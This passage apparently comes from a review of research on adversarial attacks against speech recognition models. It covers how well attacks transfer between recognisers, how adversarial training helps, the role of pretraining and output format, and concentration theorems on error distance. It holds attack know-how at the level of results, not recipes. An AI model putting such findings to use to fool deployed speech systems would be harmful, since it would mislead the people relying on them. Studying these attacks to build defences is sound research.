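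Adversarial training therefore helps considerably, though it somewhat reduces ordinary accuracy. TransferBreaker does better than the standard method here partly because it trains on the same kind of attack that the test uses, attacks against the public model. When Nafez and colleagues gave the attacker a substitute model trained with the same defence, the word error rate rose to between 37% and 49% on Polish and Portuguese. All these figures are for transferred attacks, and an attacker with the private model's weights could do at least as well.

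Adversarial examples now clearly transfer better between recognisers that share weights or self-supervised pretraining, but it is less clear that they transfer better between unrelated ones. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) still say that most existing attacks transfer poorly because attackers usually design them for a single model.

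### The role of the data

Which adversarial examples speech recognisers share depends on more than the distribution of speech. In the experiments on spoken digits, changing only the form of the output raised transfer from 42% to 99% on the same recordings. Attacks also transferred much more easily to wav2vec 2.0 models with pretraining than to those without, even though some models in both groups had learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks.

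Of the rival explanations, the one based on the recogniser's output has the strongest support, because attacks with precise targets also transferred poorly on CIFAR-10. Architecture also matters but can't be the whole explanation, since wav2vec 2.0 without pretraining resisted transfer despite having the same design as the pretrained version. As Chen and colleagues argued, a better attack can reveal transfer that a weaker one misses.

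The data may still play an important role. Recognisers that rarely output the same chosen sentence can still fail on the same altered recording, with word error rates of 63% to 91%. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues if the models rely on some of the same fragile features of speech. Disrupting a few of these shared features may be enough to spoil a transcription, while producing a whole new sentence requires many of them to respond in the same way in both models.

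The failure of chosen sentences to transfer between models also does not contradict the concentration theorems. The theorems bound the distance to each model's nearest error separately, and two models can have different errors equally close to the same recording. The error region for whole sentences is much larger than the word error rate suggests. Lingvo had a word error rate of 4.5% on Qin and colleagues' unchanged recordings, but made at least one mistake in 41% of the sentences.

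If five-second recordings followed the Gaussian model with a 1/f spectrum, at least 97% of them would be within reach of an error at an SNR of 30 dB for an error region of that size, and at least 41% for a region containing 1% of recordings. (This calculation is not from any paper.) But the error could be a single misspelt word, which the recogniser would produce for many of these recordings without any attack. The theorems give no minimum for how often an attacker can obtain a chosen sentence or make most of a transcription wrong.
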